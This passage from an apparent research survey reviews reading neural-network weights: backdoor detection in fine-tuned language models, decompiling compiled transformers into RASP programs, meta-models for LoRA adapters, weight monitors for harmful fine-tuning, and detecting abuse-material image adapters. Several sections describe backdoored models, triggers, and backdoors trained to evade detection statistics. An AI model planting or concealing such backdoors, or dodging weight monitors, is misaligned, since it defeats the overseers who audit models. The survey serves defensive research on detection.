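*Watch the Weights* (2025) trains no meta-model, so it does not require choosing which attacks to train on. Its method needs only a fine-tuned language model and the model it was fine-tuned from. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and finds the top singular vectors of the difference for each weight matrix, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed that matrix most. As the fine-tuned model runs, the method measures how closely the model's activations align with these directions. An unusually close match suggests that an input has triggered a behaviour learned during fine-tuning.

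For models with backdoors that bypass their safety training, *Watch the Weights* reports stopping up to 100% of attacks while flagging fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. The method mainly checks inputs as they arrive, so it may not expose a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT check an adapter before anyone runs it, so their AUROCs are not comparable with these figures.

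The same directions can also give some information about a model before its release. In commercial models, they revealed that fine-tuning had focused on topics such as marketing strategies and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. However, the directions show what fine-tuning changed most, whether or not it was malicious, so a person still has to decide which changes are suspicious. The directions may also miss a backdoor that accounts for only a small part of the weight difference.

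## Recovering what very small transformers compute

Some researchers have tried to recover a network's whole computation as a program, rather than only detect whether the network has a backdoor. Training a meta-model to do this requires many networks paired with correct programs, but people have worked out the programs of very few trained networks. A compiler avoids this problem by turning programs into weights, so each network it produces is already paired with a correct program.

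### RASP and Tracr

Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute, in 2021. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (counted from 0), and builds new sequences from them. Its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer:

- Map applies a function to each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does.
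- Select compares every entry of one sequence with every entry of another and records which pairs meet a condition, like an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages the selected entries for each position, like the output of an attention head.
- Selector width counts the selected entries for each position.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives a short program that sorts a list of numbers that has no duplicates. The table shows how a version of it sorts 30, 10, 20.

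| Line of the program | Result |
|---|---|
| `smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)` | 30 selects 10 and 20; 10 selects nothing; 20 selects 10 |
| `target = selector_width(smaller)` | 2, 0, 1 |
| `move = select(target, indices, ==)` | Position 0 selects 10; position 1 selects 20; position 2 selects 30 |
| `sorted = aggregate(move, tokens)` | 10, 20, 30 |

Tracr is a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of working transformers. It first lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then builds an attention head for each select-and-aggregate step and a feed-forward block for each map, often as a lookup table. Each variable gets its own places in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer's layers read from and add to. The sorting program needs two layers, one to count the smaller numbers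 and one to move each number to its place.

Tracr can supply almost unlimited training data when paired with a generator of random programs. Baker (2023) estimated in *Inverse Tracr* that one machine could compile 800,000 programs in under a day.

### From weights back to code

In *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues trained a meta-model to translate Tracr-compiled transformer weights back into RASP. Baker worked on the same problem in a master's thesis that Langosco supervised.

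Baker split the weights into weight tokens of up to 512 numbers and labeled each with the type of block it came from. The meta-model used the architecture of the language model GPT-2, had 774 million parameters, and learned from about 900,000 compiled transformers. It wrote each line of code as five program tokens: an operation, up to three inputs and the name of the result. The lines of many programs can be written in several orders, so Baker fixed one order, based on how many steps each line is from the program's inputs.

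On new transformers, the meta-model got 73.0% of program tokens right but only 0.4% of whole programs. It had the most trouble with maps. Tracr merges maps that can run in parallel into one feed-forward layer, and the meta-model often missed some of them.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, recovered far more whole programs. They trained their meta-model on about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, whose transformers had 8 to 42 weight matrices. Each matrix became one weight token, padded with zeros to a standard length and labelled with its shape, position and role. The meta-model is an encoder-decoder transformer modelled on Whisper, a speech-to-text system. The encoder processes the weight tokens, and the decoder writes the program one token at a time, with four tokens per line.

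Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs. The decoder always received the correct earlier tokens in one test and its own earlier output in the other, as it would in real use.

| Result | Decoder sees the correct earlier tokens | Decoder sees its own earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Computes the same function | 41% | 73% |
| Runs without a compilation error | 60% | 91% |

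The decoder did better with its own tokens on the last two measures, probably because it could keep later lines consistent with its earlier output. Baker's meta-model generated all its lines at once, so it couldn't do this, which may explain part of its much lower score.

A recovered program can differ from the original and still be correct. In one example, the two programs differed in a single function. One program used the absolute value of x, while the other used x if it was positive and 0 otherwise. Because x was a count, which is never negative, both gave the same results.

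Both success rates may be somewhat inflated. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, which makes it easier to match a function by luck. About 5% were exact duplicates. Unless the researchers removed duplicates, a similar or larger share of the test programs probably appeared in the much bigger training set.

### Compiled weights are unusually tidy

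The main objection to this work, which Thurnherr and Riesen raise themselves, is that compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Tracr's matrices are mostly zeros, with a few regular patterns, whereas ordinary training produces dense matrices with no obvious order, and several variables may share the same places in the residual stream. Baker points out that a fixed set of rules could decompile Tracr's output but would be of little use on anything else. A meta-model is therefore worth training mainly if it can also work on trained networks.

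Thurnherr and Riesen mention two more problems. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it reads, and even a program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person minutes to understand.

Baker tested how much the tidiness matters on two less tidy kinds of target. For the first, Baker followed Lindner and colleagues and trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream, forcing variables to share space, while leaving Tracr's other weights fixed. Baker then multiplied this matrix into the other weights. For the second, Baker trained a transformer from scratch to reproduce the output of every block in a compiled transformer. Baker trained a separate meta-model to read each kind.

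| Target transformers | Number of different targets | Meta-model parameters | Program tokens right | Programs over 90% right | Whole programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 900,000 | 774 million | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 377 million | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 71,000 | 377 million | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because the meta-models for the less tidy targets were smaller and had fewer examples. More examples would have required a lot of computation, since the compressed transformers alone took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Baker considered 60.2% impressive for weights trained from scratch. But some program tokens, such as the empty slots in lines with few inputs, are presumably easy to guess without looking at the weights, and Baker gives no score for guessing alone. Even the targets trained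 from scratch were more constrained than ordinary transformers, because they had to imitate a compiled transformer block by block.

Researchers now have other ways to produce realistic targets with known programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts Tracr's transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of normally trained transformers.

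Atkinson tried a much easier task on networks trained in the usual way. The targets were recurrent networks with 5,000 parameters, each trained on one of two rules for strings of the letters a and b. One rule accepts any string made only of a's, and the other also requires an even number of them. A meta-model learned to tell which rule a network used, but it needed more than 100,000 target networks to do this well. The second rule is harder to learn and may leave larger or differently distributed weights, so the meta-model might not have had to follow the computation.

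### Decompiling without a meta-model

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracted programs from small, ordinarily trained transformers without a meta-model. The method first rewrites the transformer as a program and then deletes the program's unnecessary parts.

The rewriting works because each input to the first layer is the sum of a token vector, t, and a position vector, p. An attention head scores pairs of inputs by multiplying them, so each score expands into four terms, much as (t + p)(t′ + p′) = tt′ + tp′ + pt′ + pp′. Each term becomes a table that a person can inspect, such as one showing how strongly each token attends to every other token. The resulting program behaves exactly like the transformer, provided a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation step. But later layers combine all the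 earlier terms, so the program's length grows exponentially with depth. A transformer with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, and one with four such layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

The method shortens the program by replacing parts of it with constants and keeping the replacements that barely affect its predictions. It then tries to replace the remaining tables with simple named operations, such as selecting a matching token. Both of the transformers above had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and their programs shrank to three lines. The program averages the tokens in the string to get the frequency of each character, then outputs the most frequent one.

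Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program made the same predictions as the transformer at every position that mattered. They trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and checked whether they still worked on inputs of 51 to 150. Decompilation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a transformer passed this check, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by simple rules). It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no transformer passed. Huang and colleagues argue that those transformers probably do not contain a short program.

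The extracted programs also show that training can produce a different algorithm from the one a programmer wrote. Tracr's sorting example counts how many numbers are smaller than each number. The trained transformer writes the sorted list one number at a time, and after the first, each is the smallest number larger than the one before. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, then 9, 10 and 15.

This approach needs no model zoo, and it checks each program against the transformer it came from. However, it has to run the transformer on sample inputs to decide what to delete, so it loses the main advantage of reading weights. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in the samples, the method would probably delete the backdoor as irrelevant. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, though parts of one might.

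### Simulating a transformer from its weights

In the first of two experiments, Kabra and colleagues asked their meta-model, a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B, for a tiny transformer's output instead of its program.

The target transformers have one layer, two attention heads and 16 hidden neurons, and their residual stream holds 8 numbers per position. Each row of a weight matrix becomes one weight token. A learned linear map expands the row's 8 or 16 numbers to 2,048, the size of the language model's word vectors. A second vector, added to the result, identifies the matrix. Training used a new target at every step, so the language model could not memorise particular weights.

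Kabra and colleagues began with a single operation, multiplying a matrix W by a vector h. The language model was trained to identify which of the result's ten entries was largest. Its accuracy stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92% around step 2,200. Without the identifying vectors, it never learned the task because it could not distinguish W from h.

Next came the target's whole feed-forward block in one pass, where accuracy stuck at 45% because the language model relied on the block's input, h, and ignored the weights. The block computes

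output = h + W₂·GELU(W₁h),

where GELU is a smooth relative of relu. Because the block adds its result to h, the output often resembles h. If h is (3, 1) and the second term is (−0.5, 1), the output is (2.5, 2), and the first entry is still the largest.

Splitting the computation into five passes, with outside code between them, raised accuracy past this plateau to 99.0%. The code handled normalisation, GELU, biases, the additions and one of the matrix multiplications in the attention layer. The language model was trained on made-up matrices first, and was already 88–93% accurate when training on real transformers began.

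This result shows that a language model can read weights precisely enough to calculate with them. It is weaker evidence that a language model can work out what a network does, because the code specified the steps of the computation. Simulating a transformer on a chosen input also gives no more information than running it on that input.

### Learning from harmless faults

In the second experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained the language model to answer 17 fixed questions about a target's weights, such as whether any neurons were dead. They call the result a weight oracle. Its training set was about 4,400 small transformers, some normal and others with deliberate but harmless faults, including dead neurons, added noise and enlarged attention weights. None had a backdoor, unlike the examples used to train most of the detectors in the previous section.

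To look for backdoors, the researchers asked the oracle 13 questions and turned its preference for suspicious answers into a score. They tested this method on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers. The results given earlier, an AUROC of 0.93 and a 20% false-positive rate at 94% detection, come from a test in which every trigger was a token in the first position.

On a harder test that mixed four kinds of backdoor, the oracle's overall AUROC fell to 0.81. The table gives the AUROC for each kind. The hand-made statistic combines the strength of the attention layer's value and output weights with the concentration of their singular values. The last column is for an oracle that started with the weight-reading components from the first experiment.

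| Backdoor | Total size of weights | Hand-made statistic | Oracle | Oracle started from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| The same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| The same, planted 50 times more weakly | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 | 0.496 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 | 0.566 |

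The hand-made statistic did slightly better than the oracle on ordinary first-position triggers, which have to pass through the attention weights it measures. It was close to guessing on last-position triggers, which mostly bypass those weights. The oracle, by contrast, did reasonably well on all four kinds of trigger. These figures are rough. If the mixed test also had 50 backdoored transformers, each row is based on only about a dozen.

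Learning to simulate transformers did not help overall. The oracle that started from the simulator had an AUROC of 0.73 on the mixed test, compared with 0.81 for the one trained from scratch. Starting from the simulator improved recognition of ordinary first-position triggers but made it much worse for weakly planted and last-position ones. Kabra and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the questions concern statistics of the weights, and answering them does not require simulation.

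The oracle's training set also included a harmless fault that closely resembles a backdoor, which makes its success with unseen backdoors less surprising. In that fault, a particular token pushes the transformer towards a particular class wherever it appears. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this is the closest thing to a backdoor in the training set. The 0.81 is a "gap-weighted" average of the questions, but they do not define "gap-weighted". If the weighting reflects how well each question separates clean transformers from backdoored ones, the detector did use some labelled backdoors.

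It is unclear how much the language model contributes. A linear classifier using only the model's early-layer activations reached an AUROC of 0.88, and Kabra and colleagues compare what happens in those layers to the hand-made statistics. They did not test whether a smaller meta-model trained on the same faults would do as well.

All the targets had about 2,000 weights, and every trigger was a single token. Kabra and colleagues expect that giving a language model every row of a target's matrices will take too much computation once the target has more than a few million parameters. Compressing the weights first might help, but they have not tested whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

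## Reading the small weight updates of fine-tuned models

LoRA adapters made it practical to read very large models, because the two thin matrices that make up an update, ΔW = BA, contain so few numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 entries each, or 65,536 together, 256 times fewer. In a language model of these dimensions, which has about 7 billion weights, an adapter that changes two such matrices in each of 32 layers contains about 4.2 million numbers, less than half as many as a ResNet-18 has.

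All adapters for one base model also share its neuron order, so a meta-model doesn't have to allow for reordered neurons. But splitting ΔW into B and A introduces a different symmetry.

### One update, many pairs of matrices

If r is the rank, any invertible r × r matrix M gives another pair with the same product:

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = B(MM⁻¹)A = BA.

For example, let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that M⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

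| Pair | Rows of the first matrix | Rows of the second matrix | Rows of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | (1, 0), (2, 1) | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 2), (2, 5) |
| BM and M⁻¹A | (1, 1), (2, 3) | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 2), (2, 5) |

The adapted model behaves identically with either pair. At rank 8, M has 64 independent entries, so every adapted matrix has a 64-dimensional family of equivalent pairs.

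Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, handled this symmetry with an equivariant meta-model called GL-net. Its layers multiply B only from the left and A only from the right, by learned matrices Φ and Ψ. M sits between B and A, so it passes through these layers untouched and cancels when GL-net multiplies the results together:

(ΦBM)(M⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ.

The researchers proved that every linear layer with the required symmetry has this form. Φ and Ψ shrink each update to about 32 × 32 numbers without computing the full product, and an ordinary network makes the prediction from those numbers. GL-net also has an equivariant substitute for relu, but the researchers often left it out because one layer was enough. Without it, GL-net amounts to probing the update from both sides with learned vectors, much as ProbeX probes a matrix from one side.

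Putterman and colleagues compared GL-net with an ordinary network given simpler inputs. They used 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion that were each trained on pictures of one celebrity, and 2,046 more that were trained on various subsets of ten image classes. They also used 2,000 adapters for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and these were trained on science questions.

| Input | Celebrity's facial attributes | Which image classes | How many image classes | Language model's accuracy (R²) |
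|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of B and A | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 0.107 |
| B and A, rotated to match a template | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 0.965 |
| Singular values of BA | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 0.983 |
| All entries of BA | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 0.987 |

The flat list did badly on every task, so the symmetry matters a lot. The choice among methods that handled the symmetry mattered less, except when the input was singular values alone. Singular values, which don't record the directions of the update, were a poor input for predicting which classes an adapter had learned but by far the best for predicting how many.

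As in the Small CNN Zoo, the training settings varied at random, which may explain much of the high R² for the language model's accuracy. Identifying which of 19 sources of questions each language-model adapter had learned from was harder. The best method, which used all entries of BA, was right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the flat list.

After training on rank-4 adapters, GL-net and the full product also predicted facial attributes well at other ranks up to 32, losing accuracy mainly at rank 1. A later version of the work, *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), reports estimating accuracy more than 50,000 times faster than standard evaluation.

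### A canonical form for adapters

To reach a canonical form, *W2T* uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each component responds to inputs along the direction v, adds something along the direction u to the output, and has a strength σ, the singular value. In the example above, both pairs of matrices give one component of strength 5.83 with u = (0.38, 0.92), and one of strength 0.17 with u = (0.92, −0.38). (Here v equals u because the product happens to be symmetric.)

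Decomposing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix directly would waste computation, so the method takes a shortcut:

1. A QR decomposition writes B as Q₁R₁, where the columns of Q₁ are perpendicular and have length 1, and R₁ is only r × r. Another writes Aᵀ as Q₂R₂.
2. The small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same singular values as ΔW, and the method decomposes that instead.
3. Multiplying the small matrix's singular vectors by Q₁ and Q₂ gives the directions u and v for ΔW.

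In the researchers' timing test, this took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct calculation. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a component unchanged, so the method uses a fixed rule to choose the signs. The directions are also not unique when two singular values are equal.

Each component then becomes one weight token. A first transformer compares the tokens within a matrix and merges them, giving stronger components more influence. A second transformer combines the matrices into one vector for the whole adapter.

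The researchers trained large collections of rank-8 adapters and kept a tenth of each collection for testing. The image adapters modify Stable Diffusion, and the text adapters modify Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Collection | Adapters | Training data of each adapter | Property to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,177 | 21 photographs of one celebrity | 40 facial attributes |
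| CUB | 11,788 | One photograph of a bird | 312 attributes of the bird |
| GoEmotions | 20,000 | One short text | 28 emotions |
| ARC-Easy | 10,000 | A full set of science questions | Accuracy on test questions |

The next table gives the AUROC for the first three collections and the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for ARC-Easy. The last column gives the NDCG@10 score on a retrieval test. The researchers used the vectors from each meta-model trained on ARC-Easy to search 1,296 adapters, trained on four other tasks, for those trained on the same task as a query adapter. NDCG@10 is 1 if the first ten results are all right, and it gives more weight to results nearer the top.

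| Meta-model | CelebA | CUB | GoEmotions | ARC-Easy | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on B and A | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 | 0.716 | 0.278 |
| Convolutional network on B and A | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.518 | 0.754 | 0.245 |
| Vision transformer on B and A | 0.491 | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.713 | 0.253 |
| GL-net | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.942 | 0.440 |
| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.954 | 0.657 |

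The three meta-models that read B and A directly scored close to chance on most of the attribute tests. When the researchers removed the canonical form from W2T and kept its transformers, its CelebA scores fell to about the same level. On CelebA and ARC-Easy, W2T was barely better than GL-net, so either way of handling the symmetry seems to work. W2T had a clearer advantage on birds and in retrieval. On emotions, an AUROC of 0.613 is still weak, which is unsurprising given that each adapter learned from a single text.

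The comparison leaves out singular values and the multiplied-out product, the two baselines that did well for Putterman and colleagues. This omission matters most for ARC-Easy, where the training settings again varied and singular values alone might have done nearly as well.

The retrieval average also combines very different scores. Each task accounts for about a quarter of the adapters searched, so a random order would score about 0.25. W2T scored 0.99 for a harder set of science questions and 0.88 for programming, but only 0.51 for yes-or-no reading questions and 0.25 for school mathematics, which is no better than random. Comparing raw weights scored 0.33 on mathematics. In practice, someone could still train a quick adapter on a few examples of a task and use it to search for better adapters. W2T averaged 0.61 with query adapters trained on eight examples and 0.72 with those trained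 on 256.

### Image concepts and the words in the prompt

The largest public collection of this kind comes from *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025). It contains 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, each trained on 4 to 15 pictures of one of 264 concepts, such as a breed of dog. The concepts belong to ten general categories, and Duszenko and Bielak tried to predict each adapter's category from its weights. They used subsets of up to 50,000 adapters because processing the full collection required too much computation.

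A network trained on the flat lists of 99,648 weights from 1,000 adapters was right 15.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 65.8% with 10,000 adapters and 93.3% with 50,000. The flat list probably works better here than in the experiments above because these adapters have rank 1, so M is a single number and the only ambiguity is in scale and sign.

Another result is hard to believe. Five statistics of the whole list, such as its mean and maximum, reached 93.2%, while hundreds of per-layer statistics reached only 63.7%, even though the per-layer statistics already determine the overall mean and maximum. The whole-list statistics also scored the same as the flat list at every collection size. An error in the experiment may explain this.

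The classifier may have recognised the category from a word in the prompts used to train the adapters instead of from the content of the pictures. Every prompt ended with the name of the general category, which is what the classifier had to predict. The layers that combine the picture with the text were also by far the most informative. A single one gave 97.0% accuracy with only 1,000 adapters, while most of the other layers gave accuracy close to chance.

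### The domain of the training data

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether a classifier can identify the general subject of an adapter's training data from the adapter's weights when the dataset is new to the classifier. Rane trained 36 adapters for a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, two on each of 18 datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. In each test, the classifier learned from the adapters for 17 datasets and then predicted the subject of the remaining dataset from its adapters. Rane fixed the procedure before training any adapters.

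| Information given to the classifier | Domain correct | 95% interval, allowing for shared datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 48 statistics of the weight update | 41.7% | 19.4–63.9% |
| Activations on 200 neutral prompts | 61.1% | 41.7–80.6% |
| Answers to the same prompts | 63.9% | 41.7–86.1% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the result for weights is not clearly better than chance. Rane had predicted that weights would be the most informative of the three. But the 48 statistics describe only the update's size, singular values and distribution over the layers, not its directions, and 36 adapters are far too few to train something like W2T. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much information the weights contain.

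It does show how easily such a test can mislead. When the classifier had been trained on one of the two adapters for a dataset, the same 48 statistics identified the dataset of the other adapter every time. An early pilot had reached 100% accuracy on domains, and Rane traced this to the classifier recognising datasets from its training. The statistics also depended on rank. After training on rank-16 adapters, the classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters "medical".

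### Training objectives and harmful compliance

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to tell from the weights whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. The study used 38 adapters for an instruction-following version of Llama-3.2-3B. Ten "healthy" ones learned to imitate good answers. Most of the others were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so that eight adapters learned to favour harmful answers and six to favour unhelpful ones.

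A logistic regression on singular values and directions separated every pair of groups with an AUROC of 1.00. However, the test sets had only two to five adapters per group, and the classifier could have used at least two shortcuts. None of the healthy adapters were trained with DPO, so it could separate them from the rest by training method alone. The harmful and unhelpful groups shared a method, but the adapters within each group apparently used the same 200 training examples and the same seed, and differed mainly in the number of training steps. The classifier may therefore have detected particular training data, as in Rane's pilot.

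Paul also tested how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests. Models with the "harmful" adapters complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for those with healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. As Paul acknowledges, most of this correlation reflects the difference between healthy adapters and the others. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also got scores near the maximum, yet their average compliance was only 15.3%. Among the adapters trained to favour harmful answers, update size and compliance were almost perfectly correlated, but both also increased with the number of training steps.

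The classifier failed on adapters that Paul made without training, by writing a behavioural direction directly into the weights. It scored all of them below every DPO adapter (an AUROC of 0.00). These adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so they do not represent a working attack well. Paul concludes that a weight monitor would need separate calibration for each training method.

### Screening for illegal material without training on it

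Some people use adapters to make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. A platform that hosts adapters can't safely check a suspicious one by running it, since generating the images may itself be a crime. It can't rely on the adapter's description either. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) found detailed training records in only 21% of the 63,288 public image adapters they examined. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore developed a screening method that needs only the weights.

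Researchers could not train a detector on illegal adapters, so they used a harmless property related to the harmful one as a proxy. They trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of adults, youths or children, and a simple classifier learned to tell the three groups apart.

The classifier reads only u₁, the output direction of the strongest component, from each of 16 layers. The reason comes from an idealised adapter with one component, ΔW = γwaᵀ, which adds γ(aᵀx)w to the layer's output for an input x. The direction a determines when the adapter acts, and w determines what it adds. Here u₁ points along w whatever the size of γ, so changing the trigger word or rescaling the adapter should not hide the subject. In a test with seven kinds of subject, u₁ gave an average AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for the input direction v₁.

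On age, the average AUROC was 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, and the researchers randomised the rank, learning rate and optimiser, so these could not give the answer away. Subjects were also still recognisable when the captions used in training were random, which rules out the problem with prompts in Duszenko and Bielak's collection. Africa and colleagues then tested the method in several harder situations:

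| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces | The score for "child" rose with the share of child faces (rank correlation 0.94) |
| 60 adapters that show the learned age only after a trigger word | Average AUROC 0.83; 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths |
| Random noise up to twice the size of the weights | AUROC 0.971 |
| New detectors for two other image generators | AUROC 0.987 and 0.978 |
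| 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects and similar subjects | No confident classifications |
| 100 adapters for people, without age labels | No confident classifications |

The study compares the trigger-word results with a chance level of 0.33, but random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the result for youths is only modestly better than chance.

The researchers take the last row as a sign that the detector reacts to age and not to faces in general. But its uncertainty could also mean that it works poorly on faces from other sources. People in pictures have some apparent age, so a detector that had learned to recognise age might be expected to confidently label many of these adapters "adult". A similar test with birds supports this concern. A bird detector trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85 on birds from another, compared with 0.957 when trained on both.

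Nobody has tested the detector on an adapter that produces abuse material. The proxy covers only the presence of children, and adding sexual content might change the weights in ways that hide the signal. An adapter trained on innocent pictures of a child should also trigger the detector, so a positive result can only be a reason to investigate further. The study did not cover adapters that change only the part of the generator that processes the prompt, and each adapter in the study had a single subject, unlike many public ones. The researchers also found, but did not publish, two moderately effective ways to evade the detector.

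Duszenko and Bielak tested for sexual content directly, using 160 adapters. Their classifier was right 98.1% of the time, but the explicit adapters were trained on anime and manga and the neutral ones on ImageNet pictures, so the classifier may have learned to tell drawings from photographs. They also chose the best layer using the evaluation results, which inflates the score.

These detectors can recognise only the categories they were trained on. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, search for a prompt that brings out whatever an adapter has learned, without a collection of labelled adapters. They use the input directions v, because a prompt z can change a layer's output strongly only if it lines up with them:

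‖ΔWz‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀz)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣᵀz)².

The method first searches, without using any images, for prompts that score highly on this measure. It then generates images for a shortlist of these prompts, with and without the adapter, and picks the prompt whose adapter images are consistent with one another and different from the base model's. Because this second step generates images, the full method can't be used on adapters suspected of producing abuse material.

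## Language models trained to describe fine-tuning from its weights

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't rely on a classifier with fixed categories and has to ask an open question, such as "What was this model trained to do?" *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) turned this into a general task. The task is to take a language model, a fine-tuned version of it and a plain-English question about how the two differ, and write a correct answer. Researchers can easily make test cases by choosing the answer first and then fine-tuning a model to make it true.

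In 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues presented *LoRAcles* at an ICML workshop. A LoRAcle is a language model that takes the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answers questions about them, without running the adapted model.

### From an adapter to tokens

A LoRAcle starts as a copy of the language model that the adapters modify. The developer, who publishes as ceselder, gives the procedure for one version in *LoRAcle*, a model card (the description published with a model). This version reads adapters for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per position.

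The procedure splits each weight update into components, as W2T does, each with an input direction v and an output direction u. The LoRAcle receives only the direction that lies in the residual stream. This is v for the query, key and value matrices and two of the three feed-forward matrices, which take their input from the stream. It is u for the attention output matrix and the third feed-forward matrix, which add their output to the stream. Each of the 48 layers has these seven matrices, and taking the 16 strongest components of each matrix gives 5,376 weight tokens.

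The LoRAcle's prompt contains 5,376 question marks as placeholders. After an early layer, the procedure adds one direction to the vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·d,

where d is the direction, rescaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and adding the direction (0, 1) gives (3, 9). The rescaling gives every token a noticeable effect, but it discards the singular values. Labels in the prompt indicate which components are strongest, but not by how much. Two different updates can therefore produce identical tokens.

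Training updates only an added rank-256 adapter, which has about 214 million parameters. The trained adapter works for only one base model, because a direction in one model's residual stream has no meaning in another's.

### Questions without human labels

To get adapters with known contents, De Schamphelaere and colleagues train each one on a small set of ordinary web documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. The published training data for *LoRAcles* has about 27,600 such sets of 1 to 22 documents each. For one set of four articles on construction work, the LoRAcle has to name the topic of the training in a short phrase, and the correct answer is "Infrastructure repair and construction projects". Other questions call for a list, a detailed description, a yes or no, or a particular fact, such as what charging technology Korea has developed for electric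 vehicles. In at least one version, the language model Claude wrote the questions and answers.

These questions mostly concern facts, but auditors usually care about behaviour, so some versions have further training stages. One stage adds training data from adapters that each give the base model a persona. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which a second language model scores the LoRAcle's answers.

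### Matched, random and mismatched weights

A language model can write a plausible answer without using the weights. To check for this, ceselder measured how well the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle predicted the correct answers for 181 new adapters when it received different weight tokens. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the LoRAcle gives to each correct word or word fragment. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability.

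| Weight tokens | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random numbers | 2.49 | 8% |
| Another adapter's | 2.68 | 7% |

The right tokens doubled the typical probability. Another adapter's tokens did more harm than random ones, which suggests that the LoRAcle bases its answers on whatever the tokens indicate.

Random tokens are the fairer comparison for judging how much the LoRAcle learns from the weights, because mismatched tokens mislead it. But random tokens are unlike anything in its training. A language model trained to answer the same questions with no weight tokens would better show how much of each answer can be guessed without the weights. The loss also improves when the LoRAcle gets only the topic right. According to the card, it reliably recovers the subject of the training data but sometimes attaches the wrong name to an event.

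The same check has exposed LoRAcles that ignored their input. In ceselder's *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a version for another language model, matched and mismatched tokens at first gave the same loss because the injected directions were too weak for that model's design. After their strength was doubled, the loss was 1.926 with matched tokens and 2.470 with mismatched ones. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes a version for adapters of varying rank that had the same problem until ceselder changed how the size of the training adapters' updates depended on rank.

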